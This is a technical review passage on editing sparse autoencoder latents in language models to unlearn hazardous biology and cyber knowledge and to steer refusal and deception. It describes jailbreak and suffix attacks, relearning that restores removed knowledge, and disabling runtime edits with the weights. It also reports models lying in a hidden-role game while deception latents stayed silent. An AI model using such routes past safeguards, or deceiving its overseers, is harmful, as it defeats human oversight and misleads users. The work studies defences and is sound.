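### Why zero ablation failed on question 841

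Latent 9163 fired on question 841, so an inactive parent latent can't explain why setting it to zero had no effect. It may not have fired on other tokens that carried the same concept, and the model could have used those tokens instead. But clamping the latent only where it fired was enough to change the answer. At least five other explanations are possible.

If absorption was partial and other latents wrote most of the direction, the theory predicts that zero ablation does little and a strong negative clamp works, which is the broad pattern Farrell and colleagues observed.

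The size of the clamp fits less well. Suppose the concept's full strength on this question was 10.88, the highest activation that latent 9163 reached on WMDP-Bio text. A clamp to −10.88 would then cancel the concept even if other latents wrote all of it. But the answer only began to change between −10 and −15, and the wrong option took over near −18. By then the clamp had probably pushed the component along the latent's direction well below zero, which is more than removing the concept requires. This estimate is rough because 10.88 understates the concept's full strength if other latents share the direction on all biology text.

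The response was also far from proportional. Moving the latent from its normal activation to zero and then to −5 should have weakened the direction steadily, yet the answer hardly changed. The researchers also plotted the logits, and the correct option's logit began to fall only in the −10 to −15 range. The logits are a useful check because an option can lose part of its lead while its probability stays above 0.99. This pattern looks more like a threshold in the later layers, or a disruption that takes effect only when it is large enough, than a concept that the model uses in proportion to its strength.

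Several redundant latents could carry similar information and fire together at full strength, so editing one would leave much of the direction in place. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes how larger SAEs accumulate latents that are only more selective versions of existing ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that latents that closely match a concept's probe direction tend to be about equally effective for steering, so editing only one may leave several near-equivalents active. Unlike absorption, redundancy leaves no gap in the broad latent's firing. Zero-ablating all the similar latents together on question 841 would test for redundancy, but it would also remove most of a partially absorbed direction.

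The concept may also have survived in the SAE's error term, which editing latents doesn't change. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes that the size of this error limits what experiments on latents can establish. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using only the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.89, which typically cuts the probability of the correct next token by more than half. Farrell and colleagues give no such figure for the Gemma 2B SAE that contains latent 9163, but that SAE uses only about 20 latents per token, so it may well leave a large error too.

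**Recovery in later layers.** About half of Gemma 2B's layers come after the edit, and they may have restored some of what it removed. Patrawala and colleagues measured only a partial correction between adjacent layers, which would more easily explain a weakened effect than no effect. Backup components that take over when the main ones fail could restore more. Farrell and colleagues left the effect of their edits on later layers to future work.

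A related problem occurs when a later token already holds the information before the edit, as happened at late layers in the spelling experiments. Latent 9163 fired mainly on the correct option, but the model gives its answer at the end of the prompt. The strong clamp changed the answer, so later layers were still using the tokens of that option. The model may also have copied enough of the original information to later tokens to keep its answer under a weaker edit.

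Latent 9163 may detect the subject of the correct option without helping the model choose it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that observations of when latents fire and what the model outputs do not, in general, determine what an edit will do. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Zero-ablating the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although the edit was a quarter as large.

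*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) also found that a latent can detect a concept without much effect on the output. It scored how well the words promoted by each latent's decoder direction match the text that activates the latent (the input score) and the latent's effect on generated text (the output score). Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Ranking latents by firing rate, as Farrell and colleagues did, uses only information about inputs.

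A broad latent can also control what a model writes without holding the knowledge that a multiple-choice test measures. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, suppressing one French latent in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its understanding of French intact. If biology latents work the same way, suppressing one could make the model less likely to write about a pathogen while it still answers multiple-choice questions correctly.

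This last explanation fits question 841 fairly well. It accounts for the flat response to weak clamps, and the random-direction result in the same model suggests that strong clamps can work there without removing anything specific. But Farrell and colleagues ran that control on a set of latents, not on latent 9163 alone. Some of the random latents they clamped on question 841 also had no effect, so a large push does not always change the answer.

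Removing latent 9163's decoder direction from the residual stream at every token would help separate these explanations. If the answer still didn't change, neither other latents nor the error term could have preserved it through that direction. If the answer did change, zero ablation must have left behind something that affects it, but the test wouldn't show whether that was in absorbing latents, redundant ones or the error term.

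### Questions that survive the clamp

Question 841 shows why an edit can fail when a latent is active. A question the model still answers correctly after the edit would be consistent with full absorption if no selected latent fired on it but the model still represented the broad concept. Farrell and colleagues report accuracy for the whole set of questions without separating those on which no selected latent fired, so the number of such cases is unknown.

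The share of questions on which no selected latent fires is probably small, because the clamp can act on any token in the question. Suppose each token has a 5% chance of activating at least one selected latent, independently of the other tokens. The chance that none fires in a prompt of 100 tokens is then $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Real latents fire in clusters around particular subjects, so the true share would be higher, especially on specialised questions. The latents could also fire only on unimportant tokens and not on the name of the pathogen, in which case absorption could preserve the model's answer even though the clamp had changed activations elsewhere in the prompt.

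Stronger clamps give some indirect evidence. Using latents chosen by a different method, Muhamed and colleagues found that active-only clamps beyond −100 removed the hazardous knowledge effectively but also lowered MMLU accuracy. If the model still answers a question correctly under a mild clamp but not under a stronger one, the question must have activated at least one of the selected latents. For these questions, the limit was how strongly the researchers could clamp the latents without damaging other abilities.

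The choice of latents also matters. Muhamed and colleagues ranked latents by their mean squared activation on hazardous text instead of by how often they fired. At equal clamp strengths, this lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 8% on average and left MMLU accuracy about the same. The new latents may have fired on questions that the old ones missed, or had stronger effects on the same questions.

RMU is a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on latents firing. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, half of the questions survived RMU and 59% survived the clamp. Many of the questions that survive clamping could therefore be ones that are hard to remove by any method, or that the model can answer from cues in the options. Questions that survive the clamp but not RMU are better candidates for absorption. Checking whether the selected latents fired on those questions would be a more direct test than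 comparing the two averages.

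## Removing hazardous knowledge with sets of latents and whole-prompt triggers

Farrell and colleagues clamped a latent only on the tokens where it fired, so their method did nothing to a biology question on which none of the chosen latents fired. Several later methods use a group of latents together to trigger an edit, and some also edit tokens on which those latents don't fire. Most of these methods score better than the original clamp. It is harder to tell whether catching cases the clamp missed explains the improvement, because the methods also changed which latents they use, how strongly they intervene, and how much harmless text they leave alone.

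### Dynamic SAE Guardrails

Muhamed and colleagues call their method Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG). They tested it on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 latents at layer 3. For WMDP-Bio it works as follows:

1. **Score the latents.** Average each latent's squared activation over research papers related to biological weapons, and again over Wikipedia text. Keep the 5% of latents with the highest ratio between the two averages. From these, select the 20 with the highest average on the weapons-related papers.
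2. **Measure the prompt.** Compute $\rho$, the share of the prompt's tokens on which at least one of the 20 latents fires.
3. **Compare it with a threshold.** The threshold is the value of $\rho$ that only 5% of Wikipedia passages exceed.
4. **Edit flagged prompts.** If $\rho$ is above the threshold, set all 20 latents to −500 on every token, whether or not they fire there. Otherwise change nothing.

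The next table compares DSG with Farrell and colleagues' clamp and with RMU on WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber, the benchmark's cybersecurity part. As before, both columns use the same question filter, so the original model scores 100%, and each method must keep 99% of the original model's MMLU accuracy.

| | WMDP-Bio (522 questions) | WMDP-Cyber (275 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
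| Farrell and colleagues' clamp | 59.22% | 52.73% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 88.00% |
| DSG | 29.64% | 26.74% |

DSG brings accuracy on WMDP-Bio close to the 25% expected from guessing. The MMLU questions used alongside it covered history, geography, computer science and human aging, so they barely test for damage to harmless biology knowledge. In a variant that needed no training text, Muhamed and colleagues searched a public database of latent labels for "Biology" and used the top 20 results. The labels mention cell functions, genetics and laboratory procedures, not weapons, yet this variant also beat RMU and the earlier clamp. A trigger that responds to biology in general would do well on both WMDP-Bio and these MMLU questions.

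### Where DSG could reach an absorbed case

Suppose a question names a virus, and the latent for dangerous biology doesn't activate on the name because a child latent represents the concept there. DSG could still act on the name for two reasons.

It detects the subject from the whole prompt. Any of the 20 latents can count towards $\rho$ on any token, so the other words in the question may be enough to flag it. The child latent may also be one of the 20, since squaring activations favours latents that fire rarely but strongly. In the spelling experiments, the latent for "short" fired about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" latent did on other words. The squared activation is then about 25 times as large, so such a latent would match its parent's score while firing on about one twenty-fifth as many tokens.

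DSG also applies an unconditional clamp to every token of a flagged prompt, so on the name of the virus it would push the model's activations against the dangerous-biology latent's decoder direction even though that latent is inactive there.

Neither feature helps if all 20 latents are silent throughout the question, because $\rho$ is then zero. DSG can therefore edit tokens that the latents miss only if some of the latents fire elsewhere in the same question. Muhamed and colleagues prove that, compared with an active-only clamp on the same latents, their trigger can only shrink the set of edited prompts. They note that it can leave dangerous prompts unedited along with harmless ones.

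Using a share of tokens also makes the trigger sensitive to surrounding text. Suppose the threshold is 20%, and at least one selected latent fires on 15 of a question's 50 tokens. Then $\rho$ is 30%, so DSG edits the question. If the same question follows 150 tokens of unrelated conversation, $\rho$ falls to 7.5% and DSG doesn't edit it. The researchers also tried a plain count of tokens, which would not have this weakness, but it was much worse at separating WMDP-Bio questions from Wikipedia text.

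### What the comparisons can separate

The gap between 59.22% and 29.64% doesn't measure the value of covering absorbed cases, because the two methods also differ in other ways. DSG did best on WMDP-Bio with 20 latents at −500, while the earlier clamp did best with 5 latents at −200. They also ranked latents differently.

A closer comparison chose latents by squared activation for both DSG and an active-only clamp. DSG removed about as much knowledge as the strong active-only clamps, or more, and unlike them kept MMLU accuracy above 99%. Strong active-only clamps were already effective on the hazardous questions, so most of DSG's advantage seems to come from not clamping latents on unrelated prompts, which allows strong clamps with little loss of MMLU accuracy.

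Some evidence suggests that clamping latents at every token also helps. With the whole-prompt trigger, clamps of only −25 brought WMDP-Bio accuracy close to its lowest level. This could be because the edit reaches absorbed tokens, or because editing more tokens, many of them unrelated to biology, has a larger total effect. Flagging whole prompts but clamping latents only where they fire would separate the effect of the trigger from that of the wider edit, but Muhamed and colleagues don't report this test.

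Their tests of the number of latents are similarly ambiguous. Clamping ten latents sometimes removed less knowledge than clamping 20, and their suggested explanation is that too small a set may not fire enough to trigger the edit. But clamping 20 latents also pushes the residual stream further than clamping ten, which could explain the difference too. With 30 latents, strong clamps began to harm the model's other abilities.

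The theory behind the scoring doesn't establish which latents matter most either. Muhamed and colleagues prove that if the model responds linearly to a latent, the latent's average squared activation is proportional to the effect of zero-ablating it. The constant of proportionality can differ between latents, so a high score doesn't guarantee a large effect. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) adds that raw activations are misleading when decoder directions differ in length, but the decoder directions here all have length 1. DSG also clamps latents instead of zeroing them. A clamp to −500 moves a latent that fires at 5 by 505 and a latent that fires at 50 by 550, so the original activation hardly affects the size of the edit.

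With DSG, the model answers about 155 of the 522 questions correctly (29.64%), while guessing on all of them would give about 130 correct answers. If the model guessed on every question the trigger flagged and kept its correct answer on every unflagged one, the trigger would have missed about 32 questions, or 6%.

Another measurement in the paper fits this estimate. The total variation distance between the values of $\rho$ for Wikipedia text and for WMDP-Bio questions was 0.90, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. A threshold that flags 5% of Wikipedia passages can therefore flag at most about 95% of the questions, so missed prompts and lucky guesses could account for nearly all the correct answers that remained. The missed prompts would be the place to look for absorption, although the latents may also have been mostly inactive on them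 because the questions contained few biological terms.

### Clamp Prime and Refusal Clamp

Khoriaty and colleagues used the base version of Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 7. They chose latents that fired often on hazardous biology texts and very rarely on harmless ones, then tried two edits.

Clamp Prime sets each chosen latent to a negative value wherever it is active. Its best version set five latents to −300. Their labels concern the coronavirus pandemic, viral RNA, viral infections, the spread of disease, and respiratory health. These subjects are fairly narrow, so the edit doesn't rely on one broad latent for dangerous biology.

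Refusal Clamp uses the chosen latents only as detectors. When any of ten latents rises above 0.05, the method sets a different latent, labelled as related to refusal, to −500. This edit doesn't target the dangerous-biology direction, so once a detector passes the threshold, it doesn't matter which latents write that direction. Absorption can therefore defeat Refusal Clamp only if it keeps all ten detectors from passing the threshold. The method then leaves the case unedited, even if another latent carries the concept. Clamp Prime uses five of the same ten latents, and the other five include latents for cybersecurity threats and for mental health during the pandemic.

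| | WMDP-Bio | MMLU (four subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.60% | 57.10% |
| RMU | 31.50% | 58.34% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.85% | 55.17% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.18% | 53.52% |

These figures cover all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, including those the original model got wrong, so they are not comparable with DSG's 29.64%. Refusal Clamp removed the most hazardous knowledge and did the most damage elsewhere. It used a stronger clamp and twice as many latents as Clamp Prime, so its lower score doesn't show that separating detection from editing works better.

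Refusal Clamp sets the refusal latent to a negative value, which pushes the residual stream away from that latent's direction, so it probably doesn't work by making the model refuse. In a test with one question, Khoriaty and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make the edited model answer correctly, but the model produced only gibberish. RMU gave the same result. The gibberish is more like the general disruption that Farrell and colleagues produced in Gemma 2B with random directions than like the removal of one concept.

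### A puzzling claim about zeros

Khoriaty and colleagues say they wanted a threshold above zero because latents are rarely exactly zero. They report that at most 19% of latents reached zero anywhere in the dataset.

It can't be true of the SAE's final activations that 81% of about 16,000 latents never reached zero, because roughly 13,000 latents would then fire on every token. The layer 3 SAEs of the same width and collection in the experiments above have an L0 of 59 or 142, so more than 99% of their latents are zero on a typical token. A JumpReLU encoder should also produce sparse output, as *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) describes.

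The claim may be a slip of wording. In the same passage, the researchers also write that latents are rarely "exactly non-zero", which is the opposite claim and fits a sparse SAE. Or they may have recorded the encoder's outputs before the JumpReLU threshold, where exact zeros would be rare.

The difference matters because the spelling experiments suggested that a clamp based on encoder outputs could reach some absorbed cases. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which values the researchers used.

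The higher threshold can't explain Clamp Prime's best result, because the published settings for the version that produced it use the paper's ordinary clamp, which acts whenever a latent is above zero. This appears to be an active-only clamp like the one Farrell and colleagues used, applied to different latents at a different layer.

### Training the suppression into the weights

All these methods act while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged, so anyone with the weights can run the model without the edit. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead uses SAEs to guide fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and the fine-tuned model runs without an SAE.

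They first looked for latents that were more active on abstracts about advanced virology than on general biology texts. They selected up to 30 latents in each of six layers for Gemma 2 2B, and up to 10 in each of 13 layers for Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned a small set of added weights to lower the selected latents' activations on the virology texts, keep the residual stream unchanged on the general biology texts, and keep the model's writing coherent.

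| | Llama 3.1 8B, WMDP-Bio | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary biology | Gemma 2 2B, WMDP-Bio | Gemma 2 2B, ordinary biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.29% | 76.81% | 55.26% | 55.27% |
| RMU | 34.54% | 67.75% | 27.79% | 48.77% |
| CRISP | 30.93% | 74.13% | 29.67% | 54.45% |

The ordinary biology questions come from MMLU's high-school and college biology tests. They are a much better check on side effects than history or geography questions. CRISP lowers accuracy on them by only one to three percentage points.

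After fine-tuning, the edit takes effect whether or not a latent fires, but the training itself depends on latents firing. On an absorbed token, a selected parent latent is already at zero, so training has nothing to reduce there. CRISP could still affect such a token. The weight changes apply to every input, so what the model learns from ordinary cases may carry over. Each layer also has its own SAE, and a case absorbed in one SAE may still activate the parent latent in another.

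The training objective contains another route. For each virology token, it adds up

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} a_i + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j$$

where $S$ is the set of $k$ selected latents, $n$ is the total number of latents, $a_i$ is a latent's activation and $\lambda$ is a constant. The second term covers every latent, including any that has absorbed the concept. In the best settings for Gemma on WMDP-Bio, $k$ and $\lambda$ were both 30. If the SAE has about 16,000 latents, reducing an unselected latent's activation then earns about a twentieth as much as reducing a selected one's by the same amount. The objective therefore puts some pressure on absorbing latents, but not much.

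Training against a latent's activation also carries a risk that clamping doesn't. In the toy model, the parent's encoder points partly away from the child's direction. Fine-tuning could therefore turn off the parent latent by strengthening the child direction, without removing any of the parent direction. The second term of the objective discourages this, because the child latent would then fire more strongly. Ashuach and colleagues don't test whether this happens, but they warn that residual information may persist in distributed representations.

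The selected latents support the earlier warning about searching by label. One of the top ten in a Gemma layer has a label about flowers and their seasonal behaviour but also fires on text about viral replication. Another has a label about financial crises but also fires on text about poisonings and terrorist attacks. An editor searching the labels for hazardous biology would have missed both.

### Reading many latents at once

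DSG's detector uses only 20 latents, and Refusal Clamp's uses only 10. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIA, a method that trains a detector on latents from several layers. For each latent, it records how often the latent has fired so far, its highest activation, and its highest activation in the first 64 tokens. A linear classifier, trained on labelled examples, combines these measurements into one score. When the score passes a threshold, ARIA replaces the response with "I don't know".

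This design is well suited to handling absorption because another latent carries the concept in an absorbed case, by definition, and a classifier that can read every latent could learn to use it. The classifier would need enough examples in which that latent matters, though. Training also penalises the number and size of the classifier's weights, which could lead it to drop a latent that helps with only a few cases.

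Li and colleagues tested ARIA on WMDP-Cyber, not WMDP-Bio, with two small models:

| | WMDP-Cyber before | WMDP-Cyber after | Change in MMLU, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 32.81% | 0.00% | −0.50 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.21% | 0.00% | −1.36 |

"I don't know" always counts as wrong, while a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so ARIA's score of zero doesn't mean that it removed more knowledge than a method that scores 25%. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that a method which redirects activations lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy on another model, Zephyr-7B, from 43.10% to 26.47%, which is about as low as accuracy can be expected to go when the model still picks an option.

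The zero is more informative about detection. Li and colleagues prove that, if the replacement response reveals nothing, leakage can't exceed the detector's miss rate multiplied by the largest possible leak. Both models scored only slightly above chance before the edit, but they would still have answered some questions correctly by luck if the detector had missed many, so it must have caught nearly all of them. This is the best result here for detection by many latents together, and it means absorption can have caused very few misses on this test.

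It isn't clear, however, that the detector identified hazardous knowledge. When Li and colleagues examined harmless questions that had triggered it, they traced several to latents for style. One latent activated on confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the hazardous training examples. A detector that relies partly on style can catch an absorbed case without any latent for the concept, but it might miss the same knowledge in a different format. Still, with ARIA applied, neither model gave any correct answers when the researchers reworded the prompts in several ways.

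### Whether the knowledge comes back

Relearning tests fine-tune an edited model and check whether the lost knowledge returns. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the well-known unlearning methods it evaluated prevented relearning on WMDP-Bio. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) took models edited with RMU or CRISP and fine-tuned them on text about the erased concepts that didn't contain the answers to the test questions. Accuracy recovered for both methods, which suggests that they suppressed some of the information instead of removing it.

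Methods that act while the model runs can stay in place during such a test. Muhamed and colleagues found that DSG slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but protected less as fine-tuning continued. ARIA's scores hardly changed. Neither method protects the model if an attacker has its weights and can switch the edit off.

Relearning is weak evidence for absorption in particular, because knowledge also returns after RMU, which doesn't use latents. Recovery shows that something was left in the model, but it could have been in absorbing latents, in the SAE error term, or in weights the edit didn't affect.

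### What an average score hides

Suppose a model correctly answers 500 four-choice questions, 50 of which are absorbed cases. One edit leaves those 50 untouched and reduces the model to guessing on the other 450, so it gets about 162 right, or 32.5%. Another edit weakens the model's knowledge equally on all 500 and produces the same score. But the first edit leaves all of the model's knowledge about the absorbed cases intact, and those cases might all concern one virus.

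An average can therefore be low despite a complete failure on a small subject, or high without any absorption. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, the 59.22% that remained after Farrell and colleagues' clamp could consist entirely of questions on which the latents fired but the clamp was too weak. The averages for Clamp Prime, Refusal Clamp and CRISP also include questions that the original model got wrong, where there may have been no knowledge to remove.

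None of these papers divides its questions into absorbed and ordinary cases. Muhamed and colleagues come closest, because DSG computes $\rho$, a measure of how often the selected latents fired, for every prompt. They plot $\rho$ for whole benchmarks, but not separately for the questions that the edited model still answered correctly.

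## Steering latents for harm, refusal and deception

Researchers also edit latents to change a model's behavior, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests or stop lying. The result is easy to check because a refusal or a lie appears in the model's reply. The parent concept is harder to identify, because a model may not represent harm or deception as a single concept. A latent labeled "harm" or "deception" can therefore fail to activate on a relevant case even when no narrower latent has absorbed it.

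### Whether harm latents have gaps

In a March 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared how well SAE latents and linear probes detect harmful intent. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs at layer 20. The harmful prompts asked for help with something dangerous, and some included a jailbreak, text meant to get past a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts quoted a dangerous request but asked only how many words it contained. The researchers trained each detector on 4,046 prompts and tested it on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks.

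Each detector's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on new ones, so the model's activations contain the information needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. No single latent separated even the training prompts that well. Combining five or more latents closed most of the gap on familiar kinds of prompts but still did distinctly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

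These failures concern whole prompts, not single tokens. Detection generally worked best with each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, so a latent that was silent on one dangerous word still counted if it fired on another. An active-only clamp on the best harm latent would probably leave some harmful prompts unedited, change some harmless ones, or both. (AUROC doesn't separate misses from false alarms.)

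Smith and colleagues suggest four explanations and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely, or may lack some of them. It may also represent misleading cues as clearly as real ones. For example, in an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful prompts.

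Absorption is one way an SAE could learn a concept imprecisely, and the report lists it among the known flaws of SAEs. But the experiments don't test whether other latents carried the harm direction on prompts that the best latent missed. Absorption could explain why combining latents helped, but so could ordinary splitting or a concept that was a mixture from the start.

Probes give more direct evidence that the SAE loses information. A probe that read only the SAE's reconstruction did 0.048 worse than one that read the full residual stream on prompts of a new kind, but only about 0.002 worse on unseen prompts of a familiar kind. The missing information is in the SAE's error term, so editing latents can't change it.

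Latents may do better on biology. Smith and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which latents detected biology-related misuse slightly better than linear probes did.

### Deception latents that stayed quiet

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied latents while models lied in an adapted party game with secret roles. The model reads a transcript of earlier rounds, learns that it leads the hidden team, and must answer when the other players ask which side it is on. An honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only a few times.

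On a Gemma 2 model, the researchers checked which Gemma Scope latents fired during the lies. Latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not fire in most cases. Of the latents they expected to fire, only one, with a label about secrecy in interactions, did so reliably.

They then used a tool from the company Goodfire to adjust more than 100 latents in Llama 3.3 70B whose labels related to deception, turning them down to −1 and, for some, up to +1. None of these changes stopped the lying. In a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, the model still called itself a snail when it led the slugs. The tool did work on simpler subjects. For example, turning down a latent for bananas kept the model from mentioning them.

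The edits may have failed because the latents weren't active, but the two experiments can't confirm this because they used different models and SAEs. The researchers observed the inactive latents in Gemma and made the edits in Llama. Latents with similar labels in the two models needn't fire on the same lies.

The meaning of the failure also depends on how the tool applies its settings. If it scales a latent's activation, neither −1 nor +1 would have any effect when the latent is inactive. If it adds a fixed amount of the decoder direction, it can steer the model even when the latent is inactive, and the failure suggests that these directions have little influence on this kind of lie, at least at the strengths tried. The banana result fits both possibilities, because a banana latent is likely to be active when the model is about to mention bananas.

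Even if the Llama latents were inactive, that wouldn't show absorption. A latent for news reports about misinformation responds to text about deception, whereas the lie in the game is a plain sentence such as "I am a Snail". The latent may represent deception as a subject rather than whether the model is being deceptive. Absorption would require another active latent to carry the deception direction. The secrecy latent is an obvious candidate, and a probe trained on lies and honest answers from the game could show whether that latent's decoder points partly along the deception direction.

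DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success without labels. They ran 149 prompts about insider trading and compared a Llama model's latent activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. Many latents taken together clearly separated the two groups. But the latents that differed most concerned subjects such as securities regulation, financial transactions and quantities in structured data, so the separation may reflect differences in prompt wording more than a general representation of dishonesty.

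### Wrong labels and changes of context

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, show how easily a wrong label could pass for absorption. They studied Llama 3.1 8B with a public set of SAEs, one for each of its 32 layers. Another language model had written the labels after reading text on which each latent fired. Several were misleading:

- A latent with the label "references to coffee" responds to the letters "coff". Steering against it removed the word "coffin" from a sentence about a funeral, and the model used words such as "casket" instead.
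- A latent whose label mentions exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responds to "exposure" in photography. Steering against it removed advice about protective glasses from a text on chemical experiments, but also removed the word "exposure" from a description of camera settings.
- A latent for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires after "cup of" or "drank", even when the drink is poison. It doesn't fire on the word "coffee" alone.

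The second of these latents shows the risk for safety work. Suppose an editor trusts its label, clamps it, and finds that the model still answers a question about explosives. The latent may not have fired on the question only because it represents the word "exposure", which the question didn't contain. In that case, its coverage would have no gap, and perhaps no other latent would carry its direction. The editor could discover the mistake by reading a wider sample of the text on which the latent fires. For an absorbed parent latent, that text would usually fit the label.

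Effects of context are harder to distinguish from absorption, because absorption also makes a parent latent's firing depend on the surrounding words. If a parent latent fires on "coffee" in one sentence but not in another, a child latent may have fired in its place, or the model may represent the concept less strongly in the second sentence. A linear probe can help tell which happened, because it would still detect the concept if the cause were absorption.

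The check also has to cover the right tokens, because a long word often spans several. Every coffee latent that fired on "cappuccino" fired only on the token "app", so someone who looked only at the other tokens might wrongly conclude that the latents had missed the word.

Labels are no better at showing how a broad concept has split. In layer 18, Ronge and colleagues found five coffee latents whose labels mentioned, for example, café culture or coffee's cultural significance. For each label, they chose ten terms that should suit it better than the other labels. The matching latent responded most strongly for only two of the five sets. An editor looking for the narrower latents that split from a broad harm latent could likewise find that their labels suggest a neat division the latents don't follow.

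The paper describes the steering method in two ways. One multiplies the latent's own output, which would change nothing where the latent is inactive. The other multiplies the latent's vector by a chosen strength and adds the result. The second description fits the findings better. For example, a latent for grief turned the continuation of "The best thing that ever happened to me was" into a sad story, although the latent was probably inactive on such a cheerful opening.

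If the method does add a vector, silent latents can't explain its erratic effects. Steering with a tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A latent for coffee and health made the model choose coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8. A latent whose label mentions pigeons made it name the American robin as an example of a bird at every strength the researchers tried. The researchers looked for such examples to test a general claim, so we can't infer from them how common these failures are.

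### Holding a refusal latent on

In an early study of refusal, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of silent latents by holding one latent at a fixed value on every token. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They gave the model one request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and collected the 52 latents that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped these latents to 12, one at a time, and counted refusals on a sample of other prompts. Latents 22373 and 20528 increased refusals most.

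The next table shows results on Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes jailbreaks, and on MMLU:

| Edit | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% |
| Latent 22373 at 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% |
| Latent 22373 at 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% |
| Latent 20528 at 12 | 79.10% | 19.47% | 57.51% |
| Both latents at 12 | 98.81% | 90.26% | 25.97% |

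The clamp strengthened refusal, but some attacks still worked. In one test, another language model led Phi-3 Mini towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. Clamping latent 22373 at 12 reduced the average success rate of these attacks from 55.92% to 32.58%. Attacks about Molotov cocktails, the subject the researchers had used to find the latent, still succeeded 45.45% of the time.

The clamp held the latent at 12 throughout those attacks, so it can't have been inactive. The attacks may have worked through parts of the model that the latent's direction doesn't affect. O'Brien and colleagues also note that since two different latents can increase refusal, natural refusals probably don't depend on just one. That would be a good reason to expect incomplete control from steering one latent, even in an SAE without absorption.

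The researchers found no refusals in the model's MMLU answers, so excessive caution alone doesn't explain the damage to its performance. The model had also become much more likely to choose option C. Clamping a latent for philosophy did similar or greater damage, so the cause seems to be the strength and breadth of the edit rather than anything special about refusal.

Weaker clamps worked well against attacks that add a string of text to a request and adjust it automatically until the model complies. Clamping both latents at 4 cut the success rate of these attacks from 53.75% to 13.00%, while the MMLU score fell by only three percentage points. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the added strings work by suppressing refusal latents, which a fixed clamp prevents. If so, overriding a latent's natural activation helps in this case. However, the attackers prepared the strings against the unclamped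 model and might do better if they could adapt to the clamp.

### A triage clamp that changed nothing

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in medical triage, where an unconditional clamp had no measurable effect. They gave 400 patient messages and notes to the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B, and 144 of these described a hazard that called for action. They counted 65 hazards that the model recognised and 79 that it missed. A linear probe on the model's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

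An SAE trained on layer 14 had 3,695 latents that were statistically associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 to their average level on hazards the model had recognised, or to twice that level, corrected none of the 79 misses and disrupted none of the 65 successes. Clamping random latents had no effect either.

This clamp acted on every token, whether or not the latents fired, so absorption can't have kept it from reaching the missed hazards. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. One simpler possible explanation is that the SAE didn't separate the model's concepts at all. They trained it on only 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, and it was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 latents active at once.

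The edit may also have been too weak. The averages used to select the latents apparently include tokens on which a latent was inactive. If the averages used for the clamp do too, the clamp would have set each latent to a low value across the whole message, reducing its activation on the few tokens where it normally fired strongly.

It's also uncertain whether the latents represented hazards. Of the 200 cases written by doctors, 132 were hazards, compared with only 12 of the 200 real messages. A detector that recognised only which set a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did much better than that, but some of the 3,695 latents may have reflected the style of the doctor-written cases, much as the question-mark latent in the DeepMind study reflected a difference between data sets.

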